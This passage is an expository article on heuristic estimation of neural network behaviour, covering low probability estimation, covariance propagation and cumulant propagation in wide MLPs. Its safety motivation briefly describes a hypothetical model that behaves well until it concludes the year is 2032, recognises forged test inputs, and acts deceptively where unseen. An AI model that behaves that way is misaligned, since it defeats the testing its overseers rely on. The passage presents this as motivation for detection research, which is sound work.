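# Heuristic estimation for neural networks: the formal and experimental results so far

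## What heuristic estimation is and how it is judged

Heuristic estimation means estimating how a neural network behaves on average, or how often it does something rare, by reasoning from the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) instead of running it on many inputs. The result is a best guess rather than a proof, and a better argument can overturn it. Most of the work comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation concerned with the safety of advanced AI. ARC is motivated by the concern that a model may behave well on every test its developers can run and still do something disastrous on an input that nobody tried.

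### The expected output of a network

Most of ARC's results on networks concern the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which is about the simplest kind of neural network there is. An MLP takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, applies a simple function to each number in the resulting list, and then does the same again with the next matrix. With two hidden layers the whole computation is

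M(x) = W₃ φ(W₂ φ(W₁ x))

where x is the input, W₁, W₂ and W₃ are the weight matrices, and φ is the function that acts on each number separately. The usual choice for φ is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones by zero. Each number in a hidden layer is the activation of one neuron. The count of neurons per layer, n, is the network's width, and the count of hidden layers, L, is its depth. Without φ the matrices would multiply out into a single one, and the average output would follow in a line of algebra. All the difficulty comes from φ.

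The average output of a network depends on how its inputs are drawn. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, draw every input number independently from a standard Gaussian, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and estimate the average of M(x) over all such inputs. The weights stay fixed throughout, so the average describes one particular network. Much of the existing theory of random networks instead holds the input fixed and averages over the weights. For a single ReLU neuron with a standard Gaussian input, the average is a textbook integral equal to 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. When hundreds of neurons feed into one another through several layers, computing the average exactly is typically infeasible, so the aim is to approximate it as accurately as possible with the available compute.

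The rule for drawing inputs must be one we can write down precisely, such as a rule for generating Gaussian noise, random bits, board game positions, or states of a simulated physical environment. We can't directly write down such a rule for the questions users type into a chatbot, which seriously limits everything that follows.

Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025), in *Competing with sampling*, imagine attaching to a model M a "catastrophe detector" C, a second program that returns 1 if the model's output is catastrophic and 0 if it is not. The average of C(M(x)) over random inputs x is then the probability of catastrophe. Estimating this probability when it is too small to detect with a practical number of test runs is called low probability estimation. Wu and Hilton (2024) formalized this task and tried it on small language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language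 Models*.

Very rare events matter for two reasons. First, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that very wide use can make low-probability events eventually certain; a failure that occurs once in a million queries will occur about a thousand times in a billion. The second reason, which ARC relies on, is that the mix of inputs changes. Wu and Hilton note that inputs that are very rare in testing can become much more common after deployment, especially when people search for them, as they do when they "jailbreak" a chatbot.

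The standard remedy is adversarial training, which searches for inputs that cause bad behaviour and then trains the model on them. It works only on the inputs the search finds. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves perfectly until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could forge newspaper articles from 2032, but a capable model might well notice the inconsistencies and recognise a test. With a good estimator, testers could randomise the details they are unsure of, such as the president's name, so that at least one of the possible forgeries is convincing. They could then estimate how often the bad behaviour occurs across the whole set, without having to find a convincing forgery.

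### Monte Carlo sampling and where it fails

The ordinary way to estimate a network's average output is Monte Carlo sampling, which runs the network on N random inputs and averages the results. The mean squared error, meaning the average squared gap between the estimate and the truth, equals the variance of a single output divided by N. Dividing this error by the variance makes it comparable across networks, and the resulting error for sampling is exactly 1/N. Halving the typical gap between the estimate and the truth therefore takes four times as many samples.

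The formula does not depend on the network, so the error is 1/N whether the network is deep or shallow, simple or complicated. This makes sampling hard to beat, but also wasteful when the network has structure that an estimator could exploit.

Sampling estimates the probability of rare events poorly. Suppose a catastrophic output has probability one in a million and the budget allows 10,000 runs. The chance of seeing no catastrophe, and so estimating zero, is (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000, or about 99%. Otherwise the estimate is at least one in 10,000, which is at least a hundred times too high. An estimate of zero also doesn't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. Wu and colleagues point out that when the true probability p is below 1/N, where N is the number of runs, sampling does worse than guessing zero every time. The mean squared error of sampling is about p/N, while that of guessing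 zero is p², which is smaller whenever p is less than 1/N.

In an example from Neyman and colleagues, the detector is known to return 1 only if three independent conditions all hold, each with probability one in a million. Multiplying these probabilities gives a 10⁻¹⁸ chance that the detector returns 1. Estimating that chance by sampling the detector's output would take roughly 10¹⁸ runs. Even if the three probabilities had to be estimated by sampling, about three million runs would be enough.

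The estimate in this example assumes that the three conditions are independent. If a single hidden trigger set off all three together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. The estimate does have an advantage over sampling, but that advantage depends on a claim about structure that can be wrong.

### Heuristic estimators and the presumption of independence

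Mathematicians often reason this way without proof, and in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) asked whether an algorithm could do the same. They start from a default rule, which they call the presumption of independence. If you have estimates for two quantities X and Y and know nothing about how they are related, you estimate the average of their product as the product of their averages. The rule applies only until someone points out a connection between X and Y.

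The main example comes from prime numbers. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. Nobody knows how to calculate rigorously how many pairs x and x + 2 below N are both prime, but if we presume that x being prime is independent of x + 2 being prime, the probability of both is about 1/(ln N)² and the expected number of pairs is about N/(ln N)². The same argument gives the same estimate for the pairs x and x + 1, but one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. Accounting for this lowers the estimate from infinitely many pairs to one. For x and x + 2, the known corrections together raise the estimate by only about 30%. One of them is that if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd and therefore more likely to be prime. Without a proof, though, we cannot rule out another consideration that would change the estimate entirely.

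A heuristic estimator is an algorithm that takes a precisely defined quantity and a set of arguments about it, and returns a number. Given no arguments, it returns a default guess, which it revises as arguments are added. Christiano and colleagues compare it with a program that checks proofs. A proof checker can't establish a result until it has a complete proof, and the result is then final. A heuristic estimator can give an estimate at any stage, and new arguments can always change it. Researchers have not settled what other requirements such an algorithm should meet.

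The same default rule can be applied to computations, where it has the same weakness. In a small logic circuit with three input bits, Christiano and colleagues treat all the gates as independent and get a probability of 30/64 that the output is 1. The true probability is 2/8. The estimate is wrong because two gates share an input, so their values tend to vary together. In an MLP, all the neurons in a layer take input from the same neurons in the previous layer, so a usable method for networks has to keep some record of how activations vary together.

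### Deducing an average versus generalising from samples

Taken literally, the definition of a heuristic estimator admits Monte Carlo sampling, since a batch of test results is also a kind of argument about the average. ARC has acknowledged this gap and wants a narrower kind of estimate, which it called "deductive" in 2022 and now calls "mechanistic". A mechanistic estimate follows from the network's structure, whereas sampling relies on observed outputs and the assumption that the remaining outputs are similar. Sampling may show beyond reasonable doubt that a circuit nearly always outputs 1 without explaining why it does.

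The requirement in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an informal account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. This applies to the parts of a network as well as the whole. For example, if two neurons are correlated on 100 sampled inputs, one may not conclude that they are correlated in general.

The same essay illustrates the difference by estimating the average value of the Liouville function over the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, a little over a billion. The function is +1 for a number with an even number of prime factors and −1 for a number with an odd number of them. Suppose one checks 1,000 of the numbers and finds 520 with the value +1 and 480 with −1, for a sum of 40. Someone who samples assumes that the unchecked numbers lean the same way, and so divides 40 by 1,000 to get an average of 0.04. The mechanistic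 estimate starts from the structural presumption that the two values are equally common and that the value at one number carries no information about the value at another. On that presumption the unchecked numbers contribute zero to the sum, so the estimate is 40 divided by 2³⁰, or about 0.00000004.

Whether an estimate is mechanistic therefore doesn't depend on whether it uses randomness. The second estimate remains mechanistic even if the numbers to check are chosen at random. Christiano and colleagues had already observed that replacing the random draws in sampling with a fixed, random-looking list would make it deterministic but not mechanistic.

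An obvious objection is that the mechanistic estimate does not generalise from the values already checked, even when they show a clear pattern. If the value had been +1 for every number, sampling would correctly give 1 after 1,000 checks, while the mechanistic estimate would be about one in a million. ARC replies that so strong a pattern must have a reason, and that the estimate will be right if someone gives the estimator that reason as an additional argument. In the Liouville case, the presumption is well supported. The equal split is a theorem, and the independence, according to the essay, would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. For a trained network, nobody supplies the reasons in advance, so the strength of ARC's reply depends on how likely they are to be found.

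The safety argument for accepting this handicap is that a deceptive model's unseen behaviour differs from its seen behaviour, and a method that never assumes the two are alike cannot be misled by that difference. But *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, December 2026) confirmed that "mechanistic" still has no formal definition, so whether a given algorithm counts as mechanistic is a matter of judgement.

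### The yardstick since 2025

For some years ARC had no concrete test of whether its estimates were good. In 2025 it adopted the test that an estimate should do at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computing. Neyman and colleagues credit this change with the group's fastest progress since 2022.

The comparison measures computation in FLOPs, floating-point operations such as single additions or multiplications. An MLP of width 256 with four hidden layers has five weight matrices and about 330,000 weights, and one run takes roughly two FLOPs per weight, or 660,000. Ten thousand samples take about 6.6 billion FLOPs and give an error of 1/10,000. If another method reaches 1/100,000 with the same 6.6 billion FLOPs, it beats sampling by a factor of ten, because sampling would need ten times as many FLOPs to match it. Such experiments usually estimate the true value by sampling too,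 using far more computation than any method under test is allowed.

This yardstick is objective and easy to apply, but it has two weaknesses. First, squared error is a poor measure of accuracy for tiny probabilities. If the truth is 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and the estimate is 10⁻¹⁰, the squared error is minute although the estimate is too high by a factor of 10⁹⁰. Wu and Hilton therefore score rare-event estimates by the ratio of truth to estimate. Second, a method can pass without being mechanistic. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads its sample points more evenly than chance would, often beats plain random sampling, but Hilton and colleagues do not count it as mechanistic. A good score therefore shows that an estimate is accurate for the compute it used, but not that it came from understanding the network.

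ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that for any computation that starts from a random input, some mechanistic estimator of the average output is at least as accurate as sampling with the same amount of compute. The estimator may need advice, meaning a description of the computation's structure that is no longer than the network itself. Stating the conjecture exactly takes some care.

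The intuition, as Wu and colleagues put it, is that choosing deliberately what to check should never be worse than checking blindly. The conjecture is bold, as they say, because it would imply that one could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play any games, by reasoning from the rules of chess and the strengths and weaknesses of each network's strategy. The principle only requires mechanistic estimators to match random sampling because Neyman and colleagues think that nothing better is possible in full generality. They expect mechanistic estimators to do substantially better on trained networks than any bound they will be able to prove, because trained networks have far more structure to exploit than the worst case.

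## Carrying means and covariances through a network

The simplest mechanistic estimates for an MLP describe each layer's activations by a few summary numbers and compute how each step of the network changes those numbers. Wu (2025), in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, called the general pattern a deduction–projection estimator, which alternates between two kinds of step. A deduction step computes exactly how the next operation changes the current description of the activations. The result is usually too complicated to carry further, so a projection step replaces it with the closest description of some simpler kind. Because the deduction steps are exact, all the error comes from the projections.

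Unlike a heuristic estimator in the original sense, such a method takes no arguments as input. Wu suggests that one can treat the choice of the simpler description as an argument, so that someone who decides to keep covariances has in effect argued that they matter.

### Means, then covariances

Christiano and colleagues set out the two simplest versions in 2022 for arithmetic circuits, computations built from additions and multiplications. Mean propagation keeps an estimate of each intermediate value's average. This is exact for additions, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. For multiplications, it treats the factors as independent and multiplies their averages. If z is a standard Gaussian, it estimates the average of z² as 0 × 0 = 0, but the true average is 1.

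Covariance propagation also tracks the covariance of every pair of values. The covariance of X and Y is the average of XY minus the product of their averages, and the variance of X is its covariance with itself. For a circuit that computes (z₁ + z₂)(1 + z₂) from two independent standard Gaussians, mean propagation estimates an average output of 0. Covariance propagation accounts for z₂ appearing in both factors and gives the correct value, 1.

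The difficulty then returns one level up. To carry on past a product XY, the method needs the covariance of XY with every other value Z, and that depends on how all three vary together. Christiano and colleagues assume that X, Y and Z are jointly Gaussian, which gives

Cov(XY, Z) = Cov(X, Z)·E[Y] + Cov(Y, Z)·E[X]

where E means the average. Their main reason is that, among all distributions with given means and covariances, the Gaussian has the highest entropy, so it builds in the least extra information. They add that if the truth is not Gaussian, it is unclear in which direction one should expect it to deviate.

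A large circuit has a great many covariances, so Christiano and colleagues also consider a version that needs less computation. It tracks only the pairs named in an argument and sets the other covariances to zero. This can give impossible answers. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, Y has covariance 0.9 with both of the others, and nobody has computed the covariance of X and Z. Setting that covariance to zero makes the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² equal to −1.2, but the average of a square can't be negative. Setting it to 0.81, the value one would expect if X and Z are related only through Y, gives 0.42. Tracking every pair removes the problem for covariances, but it comes back for the higher-order summaries described below, and Christiano and colleagues knew of no efficient way to fix it there.

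### The steps for an MLP

In an MLP the same idea takes the following form.

1. Start with the means and covariances of the input. For independent standard Gaussians these are means of 0, variances of 1 and covariances of 0.
2. Multiply by the next weight matrix W. The vector of means μ becomes Wμ and the covariance matrix Σ becomes WΣWᵀ. These now describe the pre-activations, the numbers that enter the activation function.
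3. Work out the means, variances and covariances after the activation function, taking the pre-activations to be Gaussian.
4. Discard everything else about the activations, treat them as Gaussian too, and return to step 2. After the last weight matrix, the mean is the estimate.

Only the fourth step is a projection. It uses the Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the distribution it replaces. This is the natural choice because it is also the closest Gaussian to that distribution in KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another.

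The matrix products in step 2 take most of the compute, roughly 4n³ FLOPs per layer. Running one input through the layer takes 2n² FLOPs, so covariance propagation uses about as much compute as 2n samples. At width 256 that is 512 samples, so the method is worth using only if it is more accurate than an estimate from 512 samples.

### The covariance of two ReLU outputs

Step 3 is easy for the means. If a pre-activation is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average of its ReLU is

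μ·F(μ/σ) + σ·f(μ/σ)

where f is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and F is the area under the curve to the left of that point. With μ = 0 and σ = 1 this is the 0.399 of the previous section. A similar formula gives the variance. The covariance of two ReLU outputs is harder, because it involves the probability that two correlated Gaussians are both positive. When both means are zero there is an elementary formula, but in general there is none.

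Wright, Nakahira and Moura (2024), in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*, solved this with a series that works for many activation functions. The neatest way to state it uses the Hermite expansion, which writes a function as a sum of polynomials chosen to suit the Gaussian. The first few Hermite polynomials after the constant 1 are He₁(x) = x, He₂(x) = x² − 1 and He₃(x) = x³ − 3x. Any two of different degree are uncorrelated when x is a standard Gaussian. The expansion of an activation function φ is

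φ(z) = a₀ + a₁He₁(z) + a₂He₂(z)/2! + a₃He₃(z)/3! + …

where the Hermite coefficient aₖ is the average of φ(z)Heₖ(z). For the ReLU, the coefficients from a₀ to a₄ are 0.399, 0.5, 0.399, 0 and −0.399. Stopping after the second-degree term gives 0.399 + 0.5z + 0.199(z² − 1), which is the best quadratic approximation to the ReLU in mean squared error. For a Gaussian with another mean and variance, one uses the same polynomials in (z − μ)/σ and divides the k-th coefficient by σᵏ.

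If z₁ and z₂ are standard Gaussians with correlation ρ, the average of Heⱼ(z₁)Heₖ(z₂) is zero unless j = k, and then it is k!ρᵏ. So when one multiplies the expansions of φ(z₁) and φ(z₂) together and takes the average, nearly all the terms vanish. What remains, in the general case, is the formula of Wright and colleagues:

Cov(φ(z₁), φ(z₂)) = Σ aₖbₖ Cov(z₁, z₂)ᵏ / k!, summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …

where aₖ and bₖ are the Hermite coefficients for the two neurons.

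More terms are needed when the neurons are more strongly correlated. Wu and colleagues note that in a wide random layer of width n, the covariance between two different neurons is typically of order 1/√n, so each further term is smaller by about that factor. At width 256, a typical correlation is 1/16, and the first term alone gives 98% of the covariance of two ReLU outputs. A neuron's correlation with itself is 1 at any width, so the terms for its variance don't shrink as the layer gets wider. Wu and colleagues therefore compute the variances exactly and use the truncated series only for pairs of different neurons.

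One could also compute each covariance by numerical integration, perhaps even by sampling. Wu argues that this is harmless, even in a method that is supposed to reason from structure, because each integral has only two dimensions and a computer can cover the whole space.

### A worked example with two neurons

Let z₁ and z₂ be standard Gaussians with correlation 0.6. Two hidden neurons compute h₁ = ReLU(z₁) and h₂ = ReLU(z₂), and the output is ReLU(h₁ − h₂). We want to find the average output.

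Each h has mean 0.399. The average of its square is 0.5, since the ReLU keeps half of a symmetric distribution, so its variance is 0.5 − 0.399² = 0.341. For the covariance, the first term of the series is 0.5² × 0.6 = 0.150. The second is 0.399² × 0.6² / 2 = 0.029, for a total of 0.179. The third is zero, and the fourth brings the total to 0.1795. The exact value is 0.1796.

The difference h₁ − h₂ therefore has mean 0 and variance 0.341 + 0.341 − 2 × 0.180 = 0.322, so its standard deviation is 0.568. If it were Gaussian, the average of its ReLU would be 0.568 × 0.399 = 0.227. The true average is 0.178. Treating h₁ and h₂ as independent Gaussians omits the covariance, which raises the variance to 0.682 and the estimate to 0.329. Using means alone gives an estimate of 0, because every value starts at 0 and stays there.

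| What the method keeps | Estimate | Samples with the same error |
|---|---|---|
| Means | 0 | 4 |
| Means and variances | 0.329 | 6 |
| Means, variances and the covariance | 0.227 | 56 |
| (True value) | 0.178 | |

The last column shows how many Monte Carlo samples would give the same mean squared error. Keeping the covariance removes about two thirds of the error, but the estimate is still 27% too high.

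Wu also describes a variant that avoids two-dimensional integrals by applying the ReLU to one neuron at a time and projecting back to a Gaussian after each. In this example, the variant gives a covariance of only 0.150, the first term of the series, and a final estimate of 0.246. As Wu expects, the extra projections reduce accuracy.

### What the Gaussian assumption leaves out

The remaining error comes from treating h₁ − h₂ as Gaussian, which it is not. The first layer adds no error, because the pre-activations z₁ and z₂ are Gaussian and the mean and variance of h₁ − h₂ are therefore exact. But about 35% of the time z₁ and z₂ are both negative, so both neurons output zero and the difference is exactly zero. A Gaussian variable almost never equals exactly zero. To have the same variance as the Gaussian, the difference must be larger in some of the remaining cases. Variance gives extra weight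 to large values, so it overstates the typical size of the difference, and the estimate is too high.

Cumulants measure this kind of departure. The first cumulant of a distribution is the mean and the second is the covariance. For three variables, the third is whatever is left of the average of XYZ after one accounts for the means and covariances:

E[XYZ] = κ(X, Y, Z) + Cov(X, Y)E[Z] + Cov(X, Z)E[Y] + Cov(Y, Z)E[X] + E[X]E[Y]E[Z]

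Higher cumulants follow the same pattern. The average of a product of variables is a sum over all the ways of splitting the variables into groups, where each way contributes the product of its groups' cumulants. For a Gaussian, all cumulants from the third onwards are zero, so treating a layer as Gaussian means setting those cumulants to zero. Christiano and colleagues propose this as a natural extension of the presumption of independence. It assumes that three or more variables have no relationship beyond what smaller groups of them imply, whereas the original presumption assumes that two variables are unrelated.

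In the example, h₁ − h₂ is symmetric, so its third cumulant is zero, but its fourth is 0.22. A first-order correction for the fourth cumulant lowers the estimate from 0.227 to 0.206. Cumulant propagation makes such corrections systematically.

Wide layers make the problem smaller. Suppose the output neuron receives m independent copies of the pair, each multiplied by 1/√m so that the total variance stays at 0.322. Covariance propagation still gives 0.227. Cumulants of independent quantities add, so the fourth cumulant of the scaled total is 0.22/m. The true average moves towards 0.227 as m grows, and the error falls from 0.048 with one pair to about 0.002 with ten. This happens because, by the central limit theorem, a sum of many small independent contributions is close to Gaussian even if the individual contributions are not.

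The neurons in a real layer aren't independent, because they all take input from the same previous layer. Wright and colleagues therefore describe the theorem as only a loose justification. The justification is fairly good for a wide random network, where the correlations are weak and no single weight dominates, but these conditions may not hold after training.

### Averaging over weights instead of inputs

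An older body of theory also carries variances through wide networks, and it is easy to confuse with covariance propagation. Mean-field theory, as Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016) developed it in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, takes one fixed input and treats the weights as random. The weights have mean 0 and variance σ_w²/n, and each neuron also adds a random constant, its bias, with mean 0 and variance σ_b². In a wide layer, the pre-activations then look like draws from a Gaussian with mean 0, and their variance q follows the recursion

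q_l = σ_w² · E[φ(√q_{l−1} · z)²] + σ_b²

where l numbers the layers and z is a standard Gaussian. For the ReLU the average on the right is half of q_{l−1}. With σ_w² = 2 and no biases, q therefore stays the same from layer to layer, and this is how ARC draws its random networks.

The theory describes individual networks well in some respects. Poole and colleagues found that its predicted variances closely matched those in simulated networks with 1,000 neurons per layer and an S-shaped activation function. *Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) used the theory to predict how deep a network can be before training fails. The limit depends on how many layers it takes for the activations to stop reflecting how similar two inputs originally were.

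But the theory is almost no help in estimating the average output of a particular network. Flipping the sign of every weight in the last matrix flips the sign of the output, and the flipped network is as likely as the original. The output averaged over weights is therefore zero at every input, so the prediction is zero for every network of this kind.

The actual averages are not zero. In a wide ReLU network with one hidden layer, Gaussian inputs, no biases and σ_w² = 2, each hidden neuron has an average activation of about 0.56. The output weights, which vary in sign and size, combine these into an average output that is typically about 0.8 above or below zero. The outputs for individual inputs have a standard deviation of about 1.2 around that average, so guessing zero is about as accurate as averaging the outputs on two random inputs. Covariance propagation computes this average exactly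 from the actual weights.

Mean-field theory can predict how large these averages tend to be. Poole and colleagues give a second recursion, which predicts the average product of the same random network's outputs on two inputs. For two independently drawn inputs to the network just described, it gives 0.64, which is the square of 0.8. Mean-field theory can't give the value, or even the sign, of an average for one set of weights. Wu and colleagues use physicists' terms for this distinction, calling an average over inputs with the weights fixed "quenched" and an average over weights "annealed".

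Finite-width corrections are also averages over weights. *Para-Gaussian Approximations of Random Deep Neural Networks* (2026) derives order-1/n corrections to the Gaussian theory, including a fourth cumulant that the infinite-width theory sets to zero. For ReLU networks with several inputs there is no exact formula, so the paper evaluates the corrections numerically and compares them with simulations of 32,768 random networks.

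### From Frey and Hinton to exact formulas

Machine learning researchers carried Gaussian summaries through networks for other purposes long before ARC did. To learn visual features and recognise handwritten digits, Frey and Hinton (1999), in *Variational Learning in Nonlinear Gaussian Belief Networks*, studied networks with random units, formed by passing Gaussian quantities through nonlinear functions. Wright and colleagues trace the formula for the mean of a ReLU, in the context of neural networks, to that paper.

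Gast and Roth (2018), in *Lightweight Probabilistic Deep Networks*, carried uncertainty through entire deep networks to indicate how far each prediction could be trusted. They borrowed assumed density filtering from Bayesian statistics, where it means updating a distribution on new data and then replacing the result with a simpler one. They kept only the means and variances, which corresponds to the estimate of 0.329 in the worked example. Wright and colleagues attributed the omission of covariances to the lack of an exact formula for them, which their own series then supplied. Between these two pieces of work, Christiano and colleagues at ARC studied arithmetic circuits because they wanted a simple, concrete example of reasoning from the presumption of independence.

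*Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* (Kuang and Lin, 2026) replaced the series with formulas for the ReLU, the GELU (a smooth relative of the ReLU) and three other activation functions. The formulas are exact apart from the two-dimensional Gaussian probability mentioned earlier, which still has to be computed numerically. They also cover residual layers, which add a layer's input back to its output. *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2026) has since used the GELU formula.

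Kuang and Lin tested covariance propagation on 36 small networks with three inputs and one output. Half had five hidden layers of 400 neurons and half had 20 hidden layers of 100. Some had random weights, and the others had been trained to fit ten random data points. Kuang and Lin ran each network with input variances of 0.01, 1 and 100, for 108 cases in total, and measured the KL divergence between each method's predicted Gaussian and the Gaussian with the output's true mean and variance. At the largest input variance, the typical divergence for linearisation, which replaces the network with its tangent at the average input, was about 340 times that for covariance propagation. For two versions of another standard shortcut, which runs the network on a few specially chosen points, it was about 33 and 2,000 times that for covariance propagation.

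These improvements are large, but the methods used for comparison were rather crude. A closer comparison used Bayesian neural networks, in which the input is fixed and each weight has a probability distribution. On networks with one hidden layer, fitted to real datasets, the series of Wright and colleagues became more accurate with each added term, and the exact formulas were more accurate still.

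With a single hidden layer, Gaussian inputs and any fixed weights, the pre-activations are exactly Gaussian. The method therefore needs no Gaussian approximation and gives the exact mean and variance, even for a trained network. *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons* (2026) derives the formulas for this case with the ReLU.

With more layers, the error can be arbitrarily large. Kuang and Lin give an example with two hidden layers of one neuron each. The first neuron outputs 0 or 2 with equal probability. The second outputs 1 if it receives more than 3 and 0 otherwise, and the final step multiplies this by a weight α. The true output is always zero. Covariance propagation replaces the first neuron's output with a Gaussian of mean 1 and variance 1, which exceeds 3 about 2.3% of the time, so it estimates an average output of about 0.023α. The error therefore grows in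 proportion to α.

Kuang and Lin's method does not cover the softmax function, which the attention layers of language models use, and they did not test it on large networks. Their experiments also don't show whether it beats sampling in the same computing time, because they used sampling to find the true values. On one of the 400-neuron networks, covariance propagation took 88 milliseconds, while 65,536 evenly spread sample points took 1.79 seconds. About 3,200 of those points could have been run in 88 milliseconds, and because the network has only three inputs, that many might well have given a better answer.

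## An algorithm that provably beats sampling on wide random networks

In May 2026, Wu and colleagues extended covariance propagation to higher-order cumulants. They proved that for wide random networks of fixed depth, the extended method can reach a given small error about n times faster than Monte Carlo sampling, where n is the width.

The method is called cumulant propagation. Christiano and colleagues described an early version for arithmetic circuits in 2022. In the same year, Fischer and colleagues explained how to carry cumulants through an MLP using Hermite expansions, but they implemented and analysed only the second-order case, covariance propagation. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, a post that accompanied the proof, several details of the new algorithm are essential for low error, and the researchers found them only because their goal was to beat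 sampling.

### The problem and the time to beat

The network has L hidden layers of n neurons, and its input and output each have n numbers. Every weight is an independent Gaussian draw with mean 0 and variance 2/n. An estimator receives the weights and a tolerance ε, and must estimate the average of each output over standard Gaussian inputs. Its mean squared error must be O(ε²), meaning at most a constant times ε² as n grows. The error is averaged over random draws of the weights, although each estimate is for one particular network.

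Sampling meets the requirement with 1/ε² samples. Each run takes time proportional to n², so the total time is Θ(n²/ε²), meaning n²/ε² up to constant factors.

If a formula turns the network's output into a loss, a number that measures how bad the output is, the same method can estimate the average loss by treating the formula as one more activation function. The method can also handle biases, since they only shift the means.

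### Pushing cumulants through the layers

Cumulant propagation keeps cumulants up to a chosen order K. With K = 2, it is covariance propagation. The input is a standard Gaussian, so the variances start at 1 and all other cumulants at 0. The algorithm then updates the cumulants at each weight matrix and activation function, and uses the means at the output as its estimate.

The step through a weight matrix is exact. Each pre-activation is a weighted sum of activations, Zᵢ = Σⱼ WᵢⱼXⱼ, and cumulants are multilinear, which means that sums and constant factors can be taken outside. For the third order, with the row and column of each weight written in brackets, this gives

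κ(Z_i, Z_j, Z_k) = Σ W(i, a) · W(j, b) · W(k, c) · κ(X_a, X_b, X_c), summed over a, b and c

The same pattern holds at every order, and for orders one and two it gives the Wμ and WΣWᵀ of covariance propagation. There are nʳ cumulants of order r, and multiplying in the weights one index at a time takes time proportional to nʳ⁺¹. The highest order, K, therefore takes most of the time, about nᴷ⁺¹ per layer.

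The activation function is harder. Suppose first that it is a polynomial, so that the task comes down to finding cumulants of powers. A small case is

Cov(Z₁², Z₂) = κ(Z₁, Z₁, Z₂) + 2·E[Z₁]·Cov(Z₁, Z₂)

One can derive this by drawing two points for Z₁ and one for Z₂, and listing the ways to divide the three points into groups. Each division contributes the product of its groups' cumulants, as in the previous section's formula for the average of a product. Only divisions that group Z₂ with at least one Z₁ point count, because the others cancel when one subtracts the product of the averages. Putting all three points in one group gives the first term. Pairing Z₂ with either Z₁ point, and leaving the other on its own, gives the second term twice. Wu and colleagues call each such division a diagram.

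For a polynomial of high degree the list is very long, and the ReLU is not a polynomial at all. One would like to stop after the largest terms, but any diagram can be extended with extra groups that contribute only the mean or variance of a single neuron, like the lone Z₁ point above. Means and variances do not shrink as the network gets wider, so there is no end to the terms that matter. The way out is to add up all these extensions at once, and their total turns out to be a Hermite coefficient. This gives the diagram summation formula:

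κ(φ(Z₁), …, φ(Z_r)) = Σ [product of the neurons' coefficients aₖ/k!] × Σ [product of the groups' cumulants]

The outer sum runs over the number of points, k, assigned to each neuron, and aₖ is the k-th Hermite coefficient of φ for a Gaussian with that neuron's mean and variance. The inner sum runs over the connected diagrams on those points, excluding any with a group that consists of a single point or of two points from the same neuron.

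For a single neuron the formula gives

E[φ(Z)] = a₀ + a₃κ₃/3! + a₄κ₄/4! + …

where κ₃ and κ₄ are the third and fourth cumulants of Z. The first term is the answer for a Gaussian. The fourth-cumulant term is the correction that lowered the estimate from 0.227 to 0.206 in the two-neuron example. For two neurons that are jointly Gaussian, the formula reduces to the covariance series of Wright and colleagues. For three neurons, with coefficients aₖ, bₖ and cₖ, it begins

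κ(φ(Z₁), φ(Z₂), φ(Z₃)) = a₁b₁c₁·κ(Z₁, Z₂, Z₃) + a₂b₁c₁·Cov(Z₁, Z₂)·Cov(Z₁, Z₃) + …

The second term need not vanish when the pre-activations are jointly Gaussian. This is how an activation function creates third cumulants out of covariances.

### Why order K gives an error of order 1/nᴷ

How much one can leave out depends on the size of the cumulants. Suppose for simplicity that the activations in a layer are independent. A cumulant of order r in the next layer's pre-activations is then a sum of n terms, each containing a product of r weights. A weight is typically about 1/√n in size, so each term is about n^(−r/2). If the terms have random signs, they largely cancel, and the sum is about √n times as large as one term. But in a cumulant such as κ(Z₁, Z₁, Z₂, Z₂), where each neuron appears an even number of times, the weights enter as even powers. Their product is never negative, so the weights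 don't make the terms cancel, and the sum can be n times as large as one term.

Real activations are not independent, but Wu and colleagues proved that the typical sizes are no larger than this argument suggests:

| Cumulant of the pre-activations | Typical size, at most of order |
|---|---|
| Mean or variance | 1 |
| Covariance of two different neurons | 1/√n |
| Third order | 1/n |
| Fourth order, each neuron an even number of times | 1/n |
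| Fourth order, otherwise | 1/n^1.5 |

The square of a cumulant of order r generally scales as 1/nʳ⁻¹, or as 1/nʳ⁻² in the even case. If the algorithm keeps all cumulants up to order K, the largest ones it drops are usually those of order K + 1, whose squares scale as 1/nᴷ. The mean squared error then also scales as 1/nᴷ, so keeping one more order of cumulants reduces it by a factor of about n. The exception is the even case when K is odd, which needs separate treatment, described below.

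The same counting determines where to cut off the diagram sum. The algorithm multiplies the sizes of the cumulants in a diagram and drops the diagram if the square of the product is of order 1/nᴷ or smaller. For K = 2, this leaves only the first term of the covariance series for two different neurons. The exact covariance formulas of Kuang and Lin would therefore make little difference on wide random networks, because the terms they add are smaller than the remaining error.

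### Neurons that appear more than once

This scheme fails when applied directly to a cumulant that contains the same neuron twice. The simplest example is a variance, for which the terms of the covariance series do not shrink as the network gets wider, as the previous section explained.

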